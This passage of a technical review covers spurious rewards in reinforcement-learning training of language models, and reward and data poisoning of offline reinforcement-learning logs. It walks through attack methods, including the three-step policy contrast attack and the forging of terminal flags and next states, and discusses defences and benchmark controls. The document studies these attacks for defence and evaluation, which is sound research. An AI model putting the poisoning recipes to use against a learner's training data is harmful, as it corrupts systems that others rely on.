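| 1 for putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. This resembles the hopper-medium result, but Shao and colleagues' model learns from new answers it writes throughout training. There is no fixed dataset to stay within and no penalty for leaving one, so the survival instinct can't explain the gain.

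The result also depends heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues found that rewards that work for Qwen models often fail for the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated both findings. Random and incorrect rewards clearly raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but eventually lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also did little to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a further-trained version of the same Qwen model.

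### Why random rewards could raise the score

Shao and colleagues' own explanation is a bias in the update rule. Their algorithm, GRPO, writes several answers to each problem and gives each answer an *advantage* $A$, which is positive if its reward was above the group's average and negative if it was below. For each token (a word or part of a word), let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO then maximises

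$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

The clip limits how much a single batch of answers can change the model. With coin-flip rewards, $A$ is zero on average, so without the clip the updates would cancel out over time. But with a clip of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, only negative advantages affect the update, which pushes the probability back down. After a fall of more than 20%, only positive advantages count, and they push it back up.

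The upper limit affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 5% reaches its limit at 6%, so the downward push often applies. A token with a probability of 90% would have a limit of 108%, which it can't reach, so it only gets the upward push. On average, random rewards therefore strengthen what the model was already likely to write.

For Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is *code reasoning*, or working through a problem by writing computer code without running it. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers using it from 65% to over 90%. This share also rose and fell with accuracy during training, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects newsletter article by one of the paper's co-authors. A model with less helpful habits would gain nothing from strengthening them, which would explain the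 failures on other models.

This argument covers only random rewards. A reward for one particular wrong answer doesn't cancel out on average, so the gain of 24.1 points needs another explanation. A response has to give a readable final answer to match the wrong one, so this reward may partly work as a format reward.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that the model had already seen the test problems during its original training, which is known as contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains, and the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition more recent than the model. One would expect this pattern if random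 rewards merely make it easier for the model to recall answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects contamination as an explanation for its own results because its training datasets are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but this is a weak defence because the worry is mainly about the test problems. The paper also argues that clipped updates under random rewards mostly change the model's entropy (how varied its outputs are) without extracting any useful signal. *Checking the Checkers* describes a related position that the clipping bias is too small to matter, strong models of any family improve, and the starting model's strength determines the outcome. That review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

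Part of the gain may also come from underestimating the untrained model's accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers of this kind, including that of Shao and colleagues, use baselines that are too low. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the dispute, gives the untrained model's accuracy as 64.3% instead of the reported 49.4%. On that baseline, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5 and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2, so random rewards would provide less than half the gain from correct ones.

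Experiments with prompts also suggest that training with random rewards mostly brings out abilities the model already had. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a question, sharply lowers the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models. Shao and colleagues report in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. Changing the prompt can apparently achieve much of what the random rewards did.

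These explanations lead to different predictions. If clipping causes the gain from random rewards, the gain should disappear without clipping. If the model has memorized the test problems, the gain should disappear on problems written after its training. If a poor prompt made the baseline score too low, a better prompt should raise that score by most of the gain before any training. More than one explanation could be right. None of these tests applies to the hopper, where the equivalent test is to remove the pessimism.

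*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. In one experiment, a version of OLMo 2 trained for 500 steps on strings of random tokens instead of real problems, again with random rewards. Its final accuracy depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen. In another experiment, two different starting models trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. That difference can only come from the models themselves.

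## What it means for reward poisoning

*Reward poisoning* is the deliberate alteration of rewards in training data to change what a program learns. Negating every reward in a log is a crude example, and some of the policies that Li and colleagues trained this way performed no worse than with the true rewards. Pessimism limits the harm that poisoned rewards can do, but the limit depends on the log, and with some logs the policy can still fail almost completely.

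### What the attacker can change

The attacker considered here reads the log before training and can rewrite the reward $r$ in any transition $(s,a,r,s')$. The attacker can't change the states, actions, next states or terminal flags, or add or delete records. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider this kind of attack realistic because people often supply the rewards, while the learner's own system determines the states. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists stronger attackers, who also alter actions or how the environment responds to them.

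Some attackers want the learner to end up with any bad policy, while others want a specific one, the *target policy*. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) models an attacker with a target policy as making the smallest change to the reward function that leaves the target as the only optimal policy. Large changes are easy to notice, so researchers often give the attacker a budget, such as a limit on the change to any one reward or on the total change.

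### The harm cap

A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm rarely leaves the data, whatever rewards between −1 and 1 the log contains. Let $\Pi_\iota$ be the set of policies whose expected cost for leaving the data is at most $\iota$, where $\iota$ is the largest error the theorem allows for any reward the attacker might write. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ belongs to this set, so it can't do worse than the worst policy in it:

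$$V^{\pi^*}_r(d_0)-V^{\hat\pi}_r(d_0)\ \le\ V^{\pi^*}_r(d_0)-\min_{\pi\in\Pi_\iota}V^{\pi}_r(d_0).$$

If $\iota$ shrinks to zero, the minimum approaches the true return of the worst survival policy, under the same kind of regularity condition as before. The difference between that return and the optimal one is the *harm cap*. An attacker can't exceed this cap by making the rewards more misleading, and can only choose which of the covered behaviours the algorithm learns.

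In the grid world the cap is zero because the only way to survive is to go to the key. On hopper-medium-replay it is at least about 70 points because the log lets the robot stand still forever.

The same reasoning applies to safety. If a log contains only safe states and a safe policy can stay within it, an attacker who changes only the rewards can make the robot useless but should hardly ever be able to make it unsafe. However, Li and colleagues tested safety only with true rewards.

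The cap also holds only if the pessimism is strong enough for the size of the rewards. In ATAC's code, the floor depends on the lowest reward in the log but not on the highest. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and every reward is zero, the floor is −200. An attacker who then raises the reward on the last recorded step before a deleted fall above 198 can make falling look better than standing. Clipping the rewards to their known range prevents this.

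### What the negated rewards show about the cap

ATAC still scores 91.5 on hopper-medium with negated rewards, so an attacker who poisons the rewards in that log seems to have few bad behaviours to choose from. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, where all episodes are equally long, negating the rewards lowers the score from 91.5 to 41.0, about the level of the weaker half of the log.

We can't infer the cap for the published log from either score, because Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the hopper log. An attacker who can change only the rewards couldn't do that. With the published log, a robot can stay within the data by falling, so the cap allows almost total failure.

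Xu and colleagues came close to testing this. They negated every reward in hopper-medium-expert and don't describe deleting any falls. TD3+BC's score dropped from 105.9 to 16.9. A robot that stood still for the whole episode would score about 31, so the trained robot probably fell. On the same log with the falls deleted and the rewards negated, all five of Li and colleagues' algorithms scored at least 88. The comparison is loose because the algorithms differ, and one of Xu and colleagues' results points the other way. On walker2d-medium, CQL still scored 67.7 with every reward negated, about the same as behaviour cloning.

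For halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC's score of 41.0 probably understates the harm that poisoned rewards could do. TD3+BC scored only 13.1 there with negated rewards. Li and colleagues note that the trajectories in this dataset score anywhere from 0 to nearly 100, so a policy much worse than ATAC's could still stay within the data.

### Why negation and noise are poor tests

In theory, no reward-only attack is stronger than negating every reward. Xu and colleagues consider learners that come within $\delta$ of the best policy the data supports, as measured by the rewards in the data. They prove that such a learner, trained on negated rewards, comes within $\delta$ of the *worst* supported policy. If real algorithms were such learners, any that withstood negation would also withstand every other reward-only attack.

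Real algorithms often don't find the worst policy. On walker2d-medium, PSPI scored 77.5 with negated rewards and 71.2 with zero rewards, so the negated rewards didn't lead it to the worst policy in the log. An attacker can design rewards that are easier to optimise and lead the algorithm to a worse policy.

The tuning also favoured the defender. On hopper-medium, Li and colleagues used $\beta = 10$ with the true reward and $\beta = 1$ with the negated one, which gives the false rewards less weight. A victim who doesn't know about the attack has no reason to make that switch. (On halfcheetah-medium-expert, tuning chose 0.1 for both.)

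The overall score can also fail to reveal a targeted attack. If a log covers two delivery routes of equal length, the robot would get the same score on either one, but an attacker might care a great deal which one it takes.

Random noise is a weaker test still. Suppose someone flips the sign of a randomly chosen share $p$ of the rewards. The average reward for each state-action pair becomes

$$(1-p)\,r - p\,r = (1-2p)\,r .$$

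Flipping 30% of the rewards shrinks every average to 40% of its true size. With enough data, the attack therefore changes only the scale of the averages, and the ranking of policies reverses only if $p$ is above 50%. In practice too, when Xu and colleagues flipped fewer than half of the rewards, the learner usually did almost as well as with clean data. Yet they describe random flipping as the standard attack in experiments on robust offline learning.

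### Forcing any policy when the log covers everything

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied an attacker who knows the victim's algorithm and can rewrite any reward. One of their victims estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities for each state-action pair, then computes the best policy for those estimates. They prove that if the log contains every state-action pair at least once, the attacker can make any target policy the only optimal one under these estimates.

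This is consistent with the harm cap. If the log contains every state-action pair, every policy stays within the data, so the worst survival policy is also the worst policy overall. The victim isn't pessimistic, but with this much coverage pessimism wouldn't lower the cap.

Their smallest example has two states. The program can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying forever is worth 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 9. The attacker wants the program to move at every step, with moving worth at least 1 point more than staying. The smallest change to the rewards that achieves this, measured by the sum of squared changes, is to swap them. Moving forever is then worth 10, and staying once before moving forever is worth 9.

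Ma and colleagues also bound the cost of an attack. Let $\Delta$ be the most by which any other action beats the target action in any state of the clean problem, plus the required margin. If the attacker wants to keep the largest single change as small as possible, that change lies between

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\Delta .$$

In the two-state example, $\Delta$ is 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 1.9. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Delta = 10$, they are 0.05 and 9.95. The lower bound is small here because a change repeated at every step adds up to 100 times its size. An attacker can therefore poison a long task with small changes to the rewards if they all push in the same direction.

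Pessimism can make it harder for an attacker to promote a rare action. For example, suppose a count-based algorithm faces a one-step choice and subtracts $1/\sqrt{n}$ from each action's average reward, where $n$ is the number of records of that action. The good action has 400 records, and the bad action's true reward is 0.3 points lower. The table shows how much the attacker has to add to the bad action's reward to make the two actions' penalized values equal.

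| Records of the bad action | Added to each reward | Total added |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.30 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 |

The rare action needs a larger change to each record because its penalty is 0.5 instead of 0.05, but the total change is much smaller. Limiting the change to each reward to 0.5 would stop this attack, while limiting only the total probably wouldn't.

### An attack built on the survival instinct

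In Ma and colleagues' attack, the attacker must know the victim's algorithm. *COPA* (2022), a paper on defences, still described poisoning an offline log without that knowledge as an open problem. Xu and colleagues' attack does not need that knowledge, and it takes pessimism as its starting point.

Some research on reward poisoning assumes that the victim finds nearly the best policy the data supports, citing the survival instinct as a reason to expect this. Under that assumption, an attacker can predict how very different algorithms will behave. The attacker only has to make some bad policy that the data supports score higher than every good one under the poisoned rewards. Pessimism rules out many bad policies, so the attacker can focus on those that remain.

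Their *policy contrast attack* has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a policy on the log with every reward negated. This gives a bad policy that the data supports.
2. The attacker trains a good policy on the true rewards, replaces the rewards for actions close to it with a low value, and trains again. Five rounds give five good policies.
3. The attacker returns to the original log. If a recorded action is close to what the bad policy would do, its reward goes up, and the closer it is, the larger the increase. Other actions that are close to one of the good policies get a low reward.

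Xu and colleagues gave the attacker the budget needed to flip 30% of the rewards at random. The attacker could not change any reward by more than twice the largest absolute reward in the log, and it always used a different algorithm from the victim. The table shows normalized scores, averaged over five runs.

| Log and victim | True rewards | 30% flipped at random | Policy contrast attack | All negated |
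|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| walker2d-medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| hopper-medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The policy contrast attack lowers the victim's score by 26 points on average, compared with 12 for random flipping. Most of the damage from random flipping comes from hopper-medium-replay, where the noise apparently didn't average out. On the other five logs, random flipping lowers the score by 3 points on average and the policy contrast attack by 20.

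The policy contrast attack isn't always the strongest. Xu and colleagues also adapted an older attack from online learning that promotes the actions of a random policy. With the same budget, this attack cut IQL's score on halfcheetah-medium-replay to 1.7, almost as low as full negation did, while the policy contrast attack left it at 37.8. Surviving one optimised attack therefore isn't enough to show robustness either.

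The table doesn't include attacks on ATAC or PSPI, the two provably pessimistic algorithms in Li and colleagues' experiments. How these algorithms would perform against an optimised attack on the published logs is an open question.

### Problems that resist poisoning by themselves

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, found another kind of unintended robustness, this one in online learning. They study environments in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a list of features. They prove that solving one optimisation problem shows whether an attacker can force a given target policy while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. In some environments the attacker can't, even if the learner has no defence.

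Suppose the features of the target action are exactly halfway between those of two other actions. Any linear value function then gives the target the average of the other two actions' values, which can't be higher than both. So no reward that fits the linear model can make the target the best action.

As with positive data bias, the protection comes from the problem rather than the learner, but here it arises from how the features link actions to one another. The survival instinct plays no part, because the learner collects its own data and has no fixed dataset to stay within.

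*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an attack by Wu and colleagues that changes only the rewards in offline logs from several cooperating agents. The attack makes the target policy each agent's best choice whatever the others do. If the agents learn pessimistically, the cap on harm should apply there too, but it would depend on which combinations of the agents' actions the log covers.

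### Algorithms designed for corrupted data

Some offline algorithms come with guarantees against an attacker who corrupts a share $\epsilon$ of the data. An early one is from *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Chen, Zhu and Sun (2022). Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, give its bound on the lost return, when the data covers only one good policy, as roughly

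$$H^3\sqrt{d\,\kappa\,\epsilon},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $d$ the number of features and $\kappa$ a measure of how thinly the data covers the optimal policy. Four times as much corruption doubles the bound. If the data covers all features well, the bound is proportional to $\epsilon$ itself.

Tran and colleagues extend this to problems with more features than recordings. Their bound replaces $d$ with the number of features that matter. It still grows with the share of corrupted data, and the version of their algorithm that runs in a reasonable time has a weaker guarantee.

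Two defences certify a trained policy. Li and colleagues say *COPA* covers an attacker who adds or removes up to a fixed number of trajectories. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. They certify both the action chosen in a given state and the expected return.

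These guarantees and the harm cap cover different attacks:

| | Corruption-robust algorithms | Harm cap from pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | anything in a limited share of the data | rewards only, but all of them |
| What the guarantee depends on | the amount of corruption | the worst behaviour the log covers |
| When it becomes empty | when the corrupted share is large | when the log covers very bad behaviour |

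Li and colleagues add that most robust algorithms must be given an upper limit on the corruption in advance, while the algorithms in their experiments had no information about any corruption.

A corruption-robust algorithm is more useful on a varied log with a few poisoned records, where the harm cap allows a large loss. On a log with a strong positive bias, an ordinary pessimistic algorithm may be enough even if every reward is false.

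The robust algorithms' bounds are also far too loose to use as numerical guarantees. In a task with 20 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, 10 features and $\kappa = 1$, no policy can lose more than 20 points. If we ignore constants and logarithms, Zhang and colleagues' bound falls below 20 only if the attacker corrupts fewer than one trajectory in 1.6 million.

### How a biased log misleads an evaluation

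On walker2d-expert, ATAC scores 110.2 with the true reward and 107.8 with every reward negated. A new defence tested on this log could therefore appear to preserve 98% of the score under the most extreme attack even if it did nothing, and a new attack might wrongly seem useless.

It helps to compare the damage an attack does with the damage that was possible:

$$\text{share of possible damage}=\frac{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{attack}}}{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{worst}}} .$$

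$J_{\text{true}}$ and $J_{\text{attack}}$ are the victim's scores after training on the true and the poisoned rewards. $J_{\text{worst}}$ is its lowest score after training on rewards changed in any way, by any amount. In Xu and colleagues' table, this is always the score after training with every reward negated.

| Log and victim | Points lost to the policy contrast attack | Points lost to full negation | Share of possible damage |
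|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-expert, TD3+BC | 14.8 | 77.9 | 19% |
| hopper-medium-expert, TD3+BC | 23.8 | 89.0 | 27% |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay, IQL | 6.5 | 43.2 | 15% |
| walker2d-medium, CQL | 8.7 | 14.1 | 62% |
| walker2d-medium-replay, IQL | 48.3 | 80.4 | 60% |
| hopper-medium-replay, CQL | 54.9 | 84.5 | 65% |

The attack removed more points on halfcheetah-medium-expert than on walker2d-medium, but CQL had only 14 points to lose on walker2d-medium, and the attack removed most of them.

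Similar doubts apply to comparisons between attacked algorithms. Xu and colleagues attacked four algorithms on hopper-medium-expert and concluded that AWAC was the most robust. AWAC learns by copying logged actions, with more weight on those its critic scores higher. It may have been more robust only because it depends less on rewards. Training it with all rewards set to zero would help test this. If AWAC does as well with zero rewards as it does under attack, copying is enough to explain its robustness.

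Poisoning studies therefore need a control without useful rewards. For each log and algorithm, with and without the defence, researchers should also train on zero, random and negated rewards. They should include behaviour cloning too, because an attack that changes only rewards can't affect it. If the true reward gives no advantage over zeros, researchers can't use the log to tell whether an attack or a defence works. For example, ATAC scores 88.1 on hopper-medium with the true reward and 94.0 with zeros when neither log includes the falls. Where the true reward does help, researchers should credit a defence only for the amount by which its score under attack exceeds its own score with zeros.

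All runs should keep the same episode endings. If an attacker's code accidentally dropped the terminal transitions, the attack could look very damaging, because dropping them was enough on its own to ruin CQL's performance on hopper-expert.

Researchers should also choose each algorithm's settings before the attack and keep them fixed, because a real victim couldn't tune them on the true score.

### Attacks that escape the cap

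The cap on harm depends on the log containing only transitions that really happened and marking episode endings correctly. An attacker who can edit these can do unlimited harm, sometimes with very few changes.

Terminal flags are an easy target. In the example of the robot that puts a cup on a shelf, removing the flag from successful deliveries lowers the value of placing the cup from 1 to −17, so the robot carries it around forever. This attack leaves every reward correct, so a budget that counts only changes to rewards would measure it as zero.

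An attacker can also forge next states. In the example with two branches, the algorithm avoids the short branch because its recordings end after two steps. If the attacker rewrites the last next state so that the branch seems to lead back to its own beginning, the log appears to contain a second endless loop, worth 0 like the real one. A tiny extra reward is then enough to make the algorithm prefer the forged loop. The trained policy follows it and ends up outside the real data.

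Deleting or adding records changes which survival policies exist. Without its 100 successful episodes, the grid-world log contains only routes into the lava. Adding recordings of bad behaviour that can continue forever raises the harm cap, and false rewards can then lead the algorithm to learn that behaviour.

Such attacks are most realistic when someone trains on a log that a stranger has published. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) assumes this kind of attacker. The attack finds rare sequences of behaviour and slightly changes their states and actions to resemble common ones. Altering 1% of the data by at most about 5% reduced returns by 83% on average, or by 90% if the attacker first trained a network to extract features.

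Behaviour cloning suffered as much as the other algorithms, and its return on hopper fell from 3,450 to 384. A reward-only attack can't affect cloning, so the cap doesn't apply to this result. But the drop is surprisingly large for a method trained on data that was 99% intact, and Zhou and colleagues found that deleting the rare sequences did less damage. Loss of coverage therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the result needs independent replication.

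*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) instead concentrates the changes on transitions with large Bellman errors. On walker2d, this cut CQL's return from 3,718 to 681, while random noise at the same setting left it at 3,152. This attack isn't limited to rewards either. Neither paper discusses the survival instinct or includes runs with uninformative rewards, so their results don't show how much of each victim's original score depended on the rewards.

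## What it means for offline reinforcement learning benchmarks

On some D4RL datasets, an offline algorithm can score just as highly without useful rewards as with them. A higher score on those datasets therefore doesn't show that a new algorithm makes better use of the logged rewards than its rivals, although readers usually conclude that it does.

On hopper-medium with the true reward, PSPI scores 94.5, CQL 85.0, ATAC 84.8, the Decision Transformer 62.4 and IQL 57.4. ATAC trained with every reward set to zero, and with the falls removed from its data, scores 94.0, which would rank second. On walker2d-expert, all five algorithms score between 108.3 and 110.9 with the true reward, and behaviour cloning, which uses no rewards, scores 108.3, so better use of the rewards could hardly raise the score.

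Li and colleagues warn that a log's bias can give some algorithms a hidden advantage. On hopper-medium, ATAC and PSPI benefit from the bias more than IQL does, so it can change which algorithm performs best.

### An early test with zero and constant rewards

Two years earlier, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) had encountered the same problem in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*. They wanted to learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of logged behaviour, then use it to train a policy. Before choosing test tasks, they checked which ones needed a learned reward at all.

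They took 17 D4RL logs and replaced every reward with either zero or the log's average reward. They tested four algorithms: AWR, CQL, and two methods called BCQ and BEAR that keep the policy close to the logged actions. Their published table covers only AWR, with three seeds per result. These are the returns on some of the logs:

| Log | True reward | Zero | Average | Random policy | Degradation |
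|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| kitchen-complete | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 25.0% |
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 669.9 | 560.5 | 401.7 | −285.8 | 11.4% |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3898.3 | 3984.4 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
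| hopper-medium | 1152.1 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| hopper-random | 123.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 18.3 | 0.0% |

The first two tasks are mazes. Flow-merge involves directing traffic where vehicles merge onto a highway, and in the kitchen task a robot arm handles objects such as a kettle and a microwave. The fifth column's original heading is just "random". Its values are the same for every log of a given robot, so they appear to come from a random policy rather than from training on random rewards.

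The last column is the *degradation percentage* from the 2023 journal version by Shin and colleagues:

$$100\% \times \frac{\max(J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{best}},\,0)}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_{\text{worst}}$ are the highest and lowest of the three returns obtained without the true reward. On halfcheetah-medium, the true reward adds 111.6 points to the best alternative, out of a range of 4,381.8, which gives 2.5%.

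The maze logs are at the opposite extreme from expert data, because copying their random trips doesn't lead to the target. On maze2d-medium, AWR trained with uninformative rewards did worse than a random policy.

Shin and colleagues kept the five logs at the top of the table for their main experiments, using a threshold of 20%. The evidence for the last two, halfcheetah-random and kitchen-complete, is weaker than for the mazes. The 2021 version divided by the size of the true-reward return and used a threshold of 25%. Halfcheetah-random had a degradation of 539% in that version because AWR's return there was only 11. With the later formula, the same returns give 20.0%, right at the new threshold. For kitchen-complete, the true and zero rewards both gave 0.3, so the 25% degradation depends on digits that the table doesn't show. The entry for another kitchen log, kitchen-mixed, looks like a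 misprint. It lists a degradation of 16.7%, but the formula gives zero when the average reward does better than the true one, as it did there.

A low degradation percentage can also mean that AWR trained badly, as on hopper-medium-replay. With the true reward, AWR's return was 4,096 on halfcheetah-medium but 670 on halfcheetah-medium-expert, so the 11.4% degradation on halfcheetah-medium-expert is weak evidence about how much that log needs a reward.

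AWR did better with the average reward than with zeros on all five hopper logs, but neither was consistently better on the halfcheetah logs. A likely reason is that the average hopper reward is positive and so works like an alive bonus. Shin and colleagues don't describe removing any falls, so a constant reward probably still carried some information on these logs.

They also added tasks in which the user wants behaviour that the log isn't biased towards. In one, the ball had to reach its target in the medium maze without entering a region in the middle. After 25 comparisons between clips, the policy took the longer way round. In an open maze, they used a log of trips between random points to teach circling in either direction, tracing a 2 or a Z, and staying near the top. In their cart-and-pole task, the pole was upright for 23 of 200 steps in the random recordings and for 111 after training.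 A policy that ignores the reward can't do well on all of these tasks, because several require different behaviour from the same log.

### Why comparisons of learned rewards suffer most

Offline benchmarks can be misleading when researchers use them to compare ways of learning a reward. These comparisons usually keep the algorithm fixed and vary only the reward. If the policy barely depends on the reward, the scores provide almost no information about the quality of the learned rewards, and a method that has learned nothing useful can appear to work. Comparisons between offline algorithms are still informative because every algorithm trains on the same rewards.

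Shin and colleagues' own results show how misleading this can be. They tested five ways of choosing which clips to show people, and simulated the people's answers using the true reward. The table gives the range of scores for the five learned rewards, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 100. The last two columns convert the returns above to the same scale.

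| Log | Five learned rewards | Average reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 94.4 to 103.0 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| hopper-medium | 89.4 to 93.6 | 103.6 | 83.4 |
| maze2d-umaze | 61.3 to 93.5 | 12.8 | 10.0 |
| maze2d-medium | 44.4 to 86.4 | −15.9 | −11.5 |

On hopper-medium, all five methods recover about 90% of the performance of the true reward, but a constant reward does better than any of them. The 90% figure alone therefore doesn't show that a method learned a useful reward. On halfcheetah-medium, some learned rewards score higher than uninformative rewards and others score lower, so that dataset can't separate a good reward from a useless one.

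In the mazes, the learned rewards lead to much higher scores than the uninformative ones, and the best and worst methods differ by 32 to 42 points. The methods clearly learned something there, and some learned more than others. Shin and colleagues also had six people teach the ball a goal in the medium maze. The best version of their method had a return of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 34.5 for all-zero rewards.

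### Reporting wrong-reward scores beside true-reward scores

Li and colleagues recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true ones, to separate what it gains by maximising returns from what it gains through the survival instinct and the data's bias. A simple way to combine the results is to subtract the best wrong-reward score from the true-reward score:

$$J_{\text{true}} - \max\{J_{\text{zero}},\,J_{\text{rand}},\,J_{\text{neg}}\}.$$

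Equation 3, the estimate of positive data bias, uses the *lowest* of these three scores because it is about the worst case. Here the highest is more suitable, because the aim is to find out how well an algorithm can do without correct rewards. For ATAC, the differences on three logs are:

| Log | True reward | Best wrong reward | Difference | Difference without falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 84.8 | 94.0 | −9.2 | −5.9 |
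| hopper-medium-replay | 101.5 | 77.2 | 24.3 | 22.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 91.5 | 46.4 | 45.1 | 45.1 |

Both scores in the last column come from logs without falls, so they can be compared directly. (The halfcheetah logs had no falls to remove.) The true reward adds nothing on hopper-medium and accounts for about half of ATAC's score on halfcheetah-medium-expert.

The difference in the fourth column exceeds 10 points on only three of the 15 D4RL logs in the experiments: the two in the table and walker2d-medium-replay, where it is 18.5. It is within 3 points of zero on six others. Most of these logs are therefore poorly suited to showing that ATAC makes good use of rewards.

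Running the control with three wrong rewards quadruples the amount of training, but using only the zero reward just doubles it. For ATAC, training with the zero reward scored within a point of the best wrong reward on 12 of the 15 datasets.

### What the difference can and can't show

A large positive difference is good evidence that the algorithm used information in the reward, but a small one is harder to interpret. On hopper-expert, ATAC scores 111.1 with the true reward and 110.9 with zeros, which may only mean that there was no room for improvement. On halfcheetah-random, ATAC scores 2.2 with every reward, but CQL scores 30.7 with the true reward and at most 1.0 with a wrong one, so that log does contain something to learn. The difference depends on both the algorithm and the log, so a small difference for one algorithm doesn't mean that the log is useless for testing others.

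Nor is the difference a good way to rank algorithms. These are the results on halfcheetah-medium-expert, where behaviour cloning scores 67.9:

| Algorithm | True reward | Best wrong reward | Difference | Lead over cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 45.1 | 23.6 |
| PSPI | 86.7 | 52.6 | 34.1 | 18.8 |
| IQL | 94.8 | 70.8 | 24.0 | 26.9 |
| DT | 78.8 | 81.1 | −2.3 | 10.9 |
| CQL | 75.2 | 81.2 | −6.0 | 7.3 |

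ATAC has the largest difference, but IQL has the highest score with the true reward. ATAC's difference is larger mostly because it scores so badly without correct rewards. If researchers ranked algorithms by this difference, a developer could raise an algorithm's rank by making it score worse when the reward is wrong.

CQL's row shows why behaviour cloning isn't a sufficient control. CQL beats cloning by 7.3 points with the true reward and by 13.3 points when every reward is set to zero, so the gain must come from some feature of the algorithm or its training other than the reward. A useful report therefore gives all the scores, including the one for cloning, so that readers can calculate the differences themselves.

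Two details can distort the result. The highest of three noisy scores tends to be a little too high, especially with few seeds, which makes the difference too small. And if a researcher tunes only for the true reward and reuses those settings for the control, the control will look worse than it should. Li and colleagues avoided this by tuning the wrong-reward runs separately.

### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

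Much of the field still depends on the logs with these problems. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reimplemented twelve offline algorithms and found that the original papers for most of them had used only two groups of D4RL tasks, the locomotion tasks and those with a simulated robot hand called Adroit. The three model-based algorithms they tested did not beat behaviour cloning on any log outside locomotion.

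They recommend nine D4RL logs as a broader starting point. Three are the locomotion logs hopper-medium, halfcheetah-medium-expert and walker2d-medium-replay. The others are three Adroit logs, kitchen-mixed, and one log each from the point-robot and four-legged-robot mazes. The true reward helps ATAC considerably on two of the three locomotion logs but not on hopper-medium. The mazes probably need a reward too, since Shin and colleagues found large losses on two smaller mazes of the same kind. The list is therefore better than D4RL's locomotion tasks alone, but a control is still needed. The main comparison includes behaviour cloning but no runs with wrong rewards.

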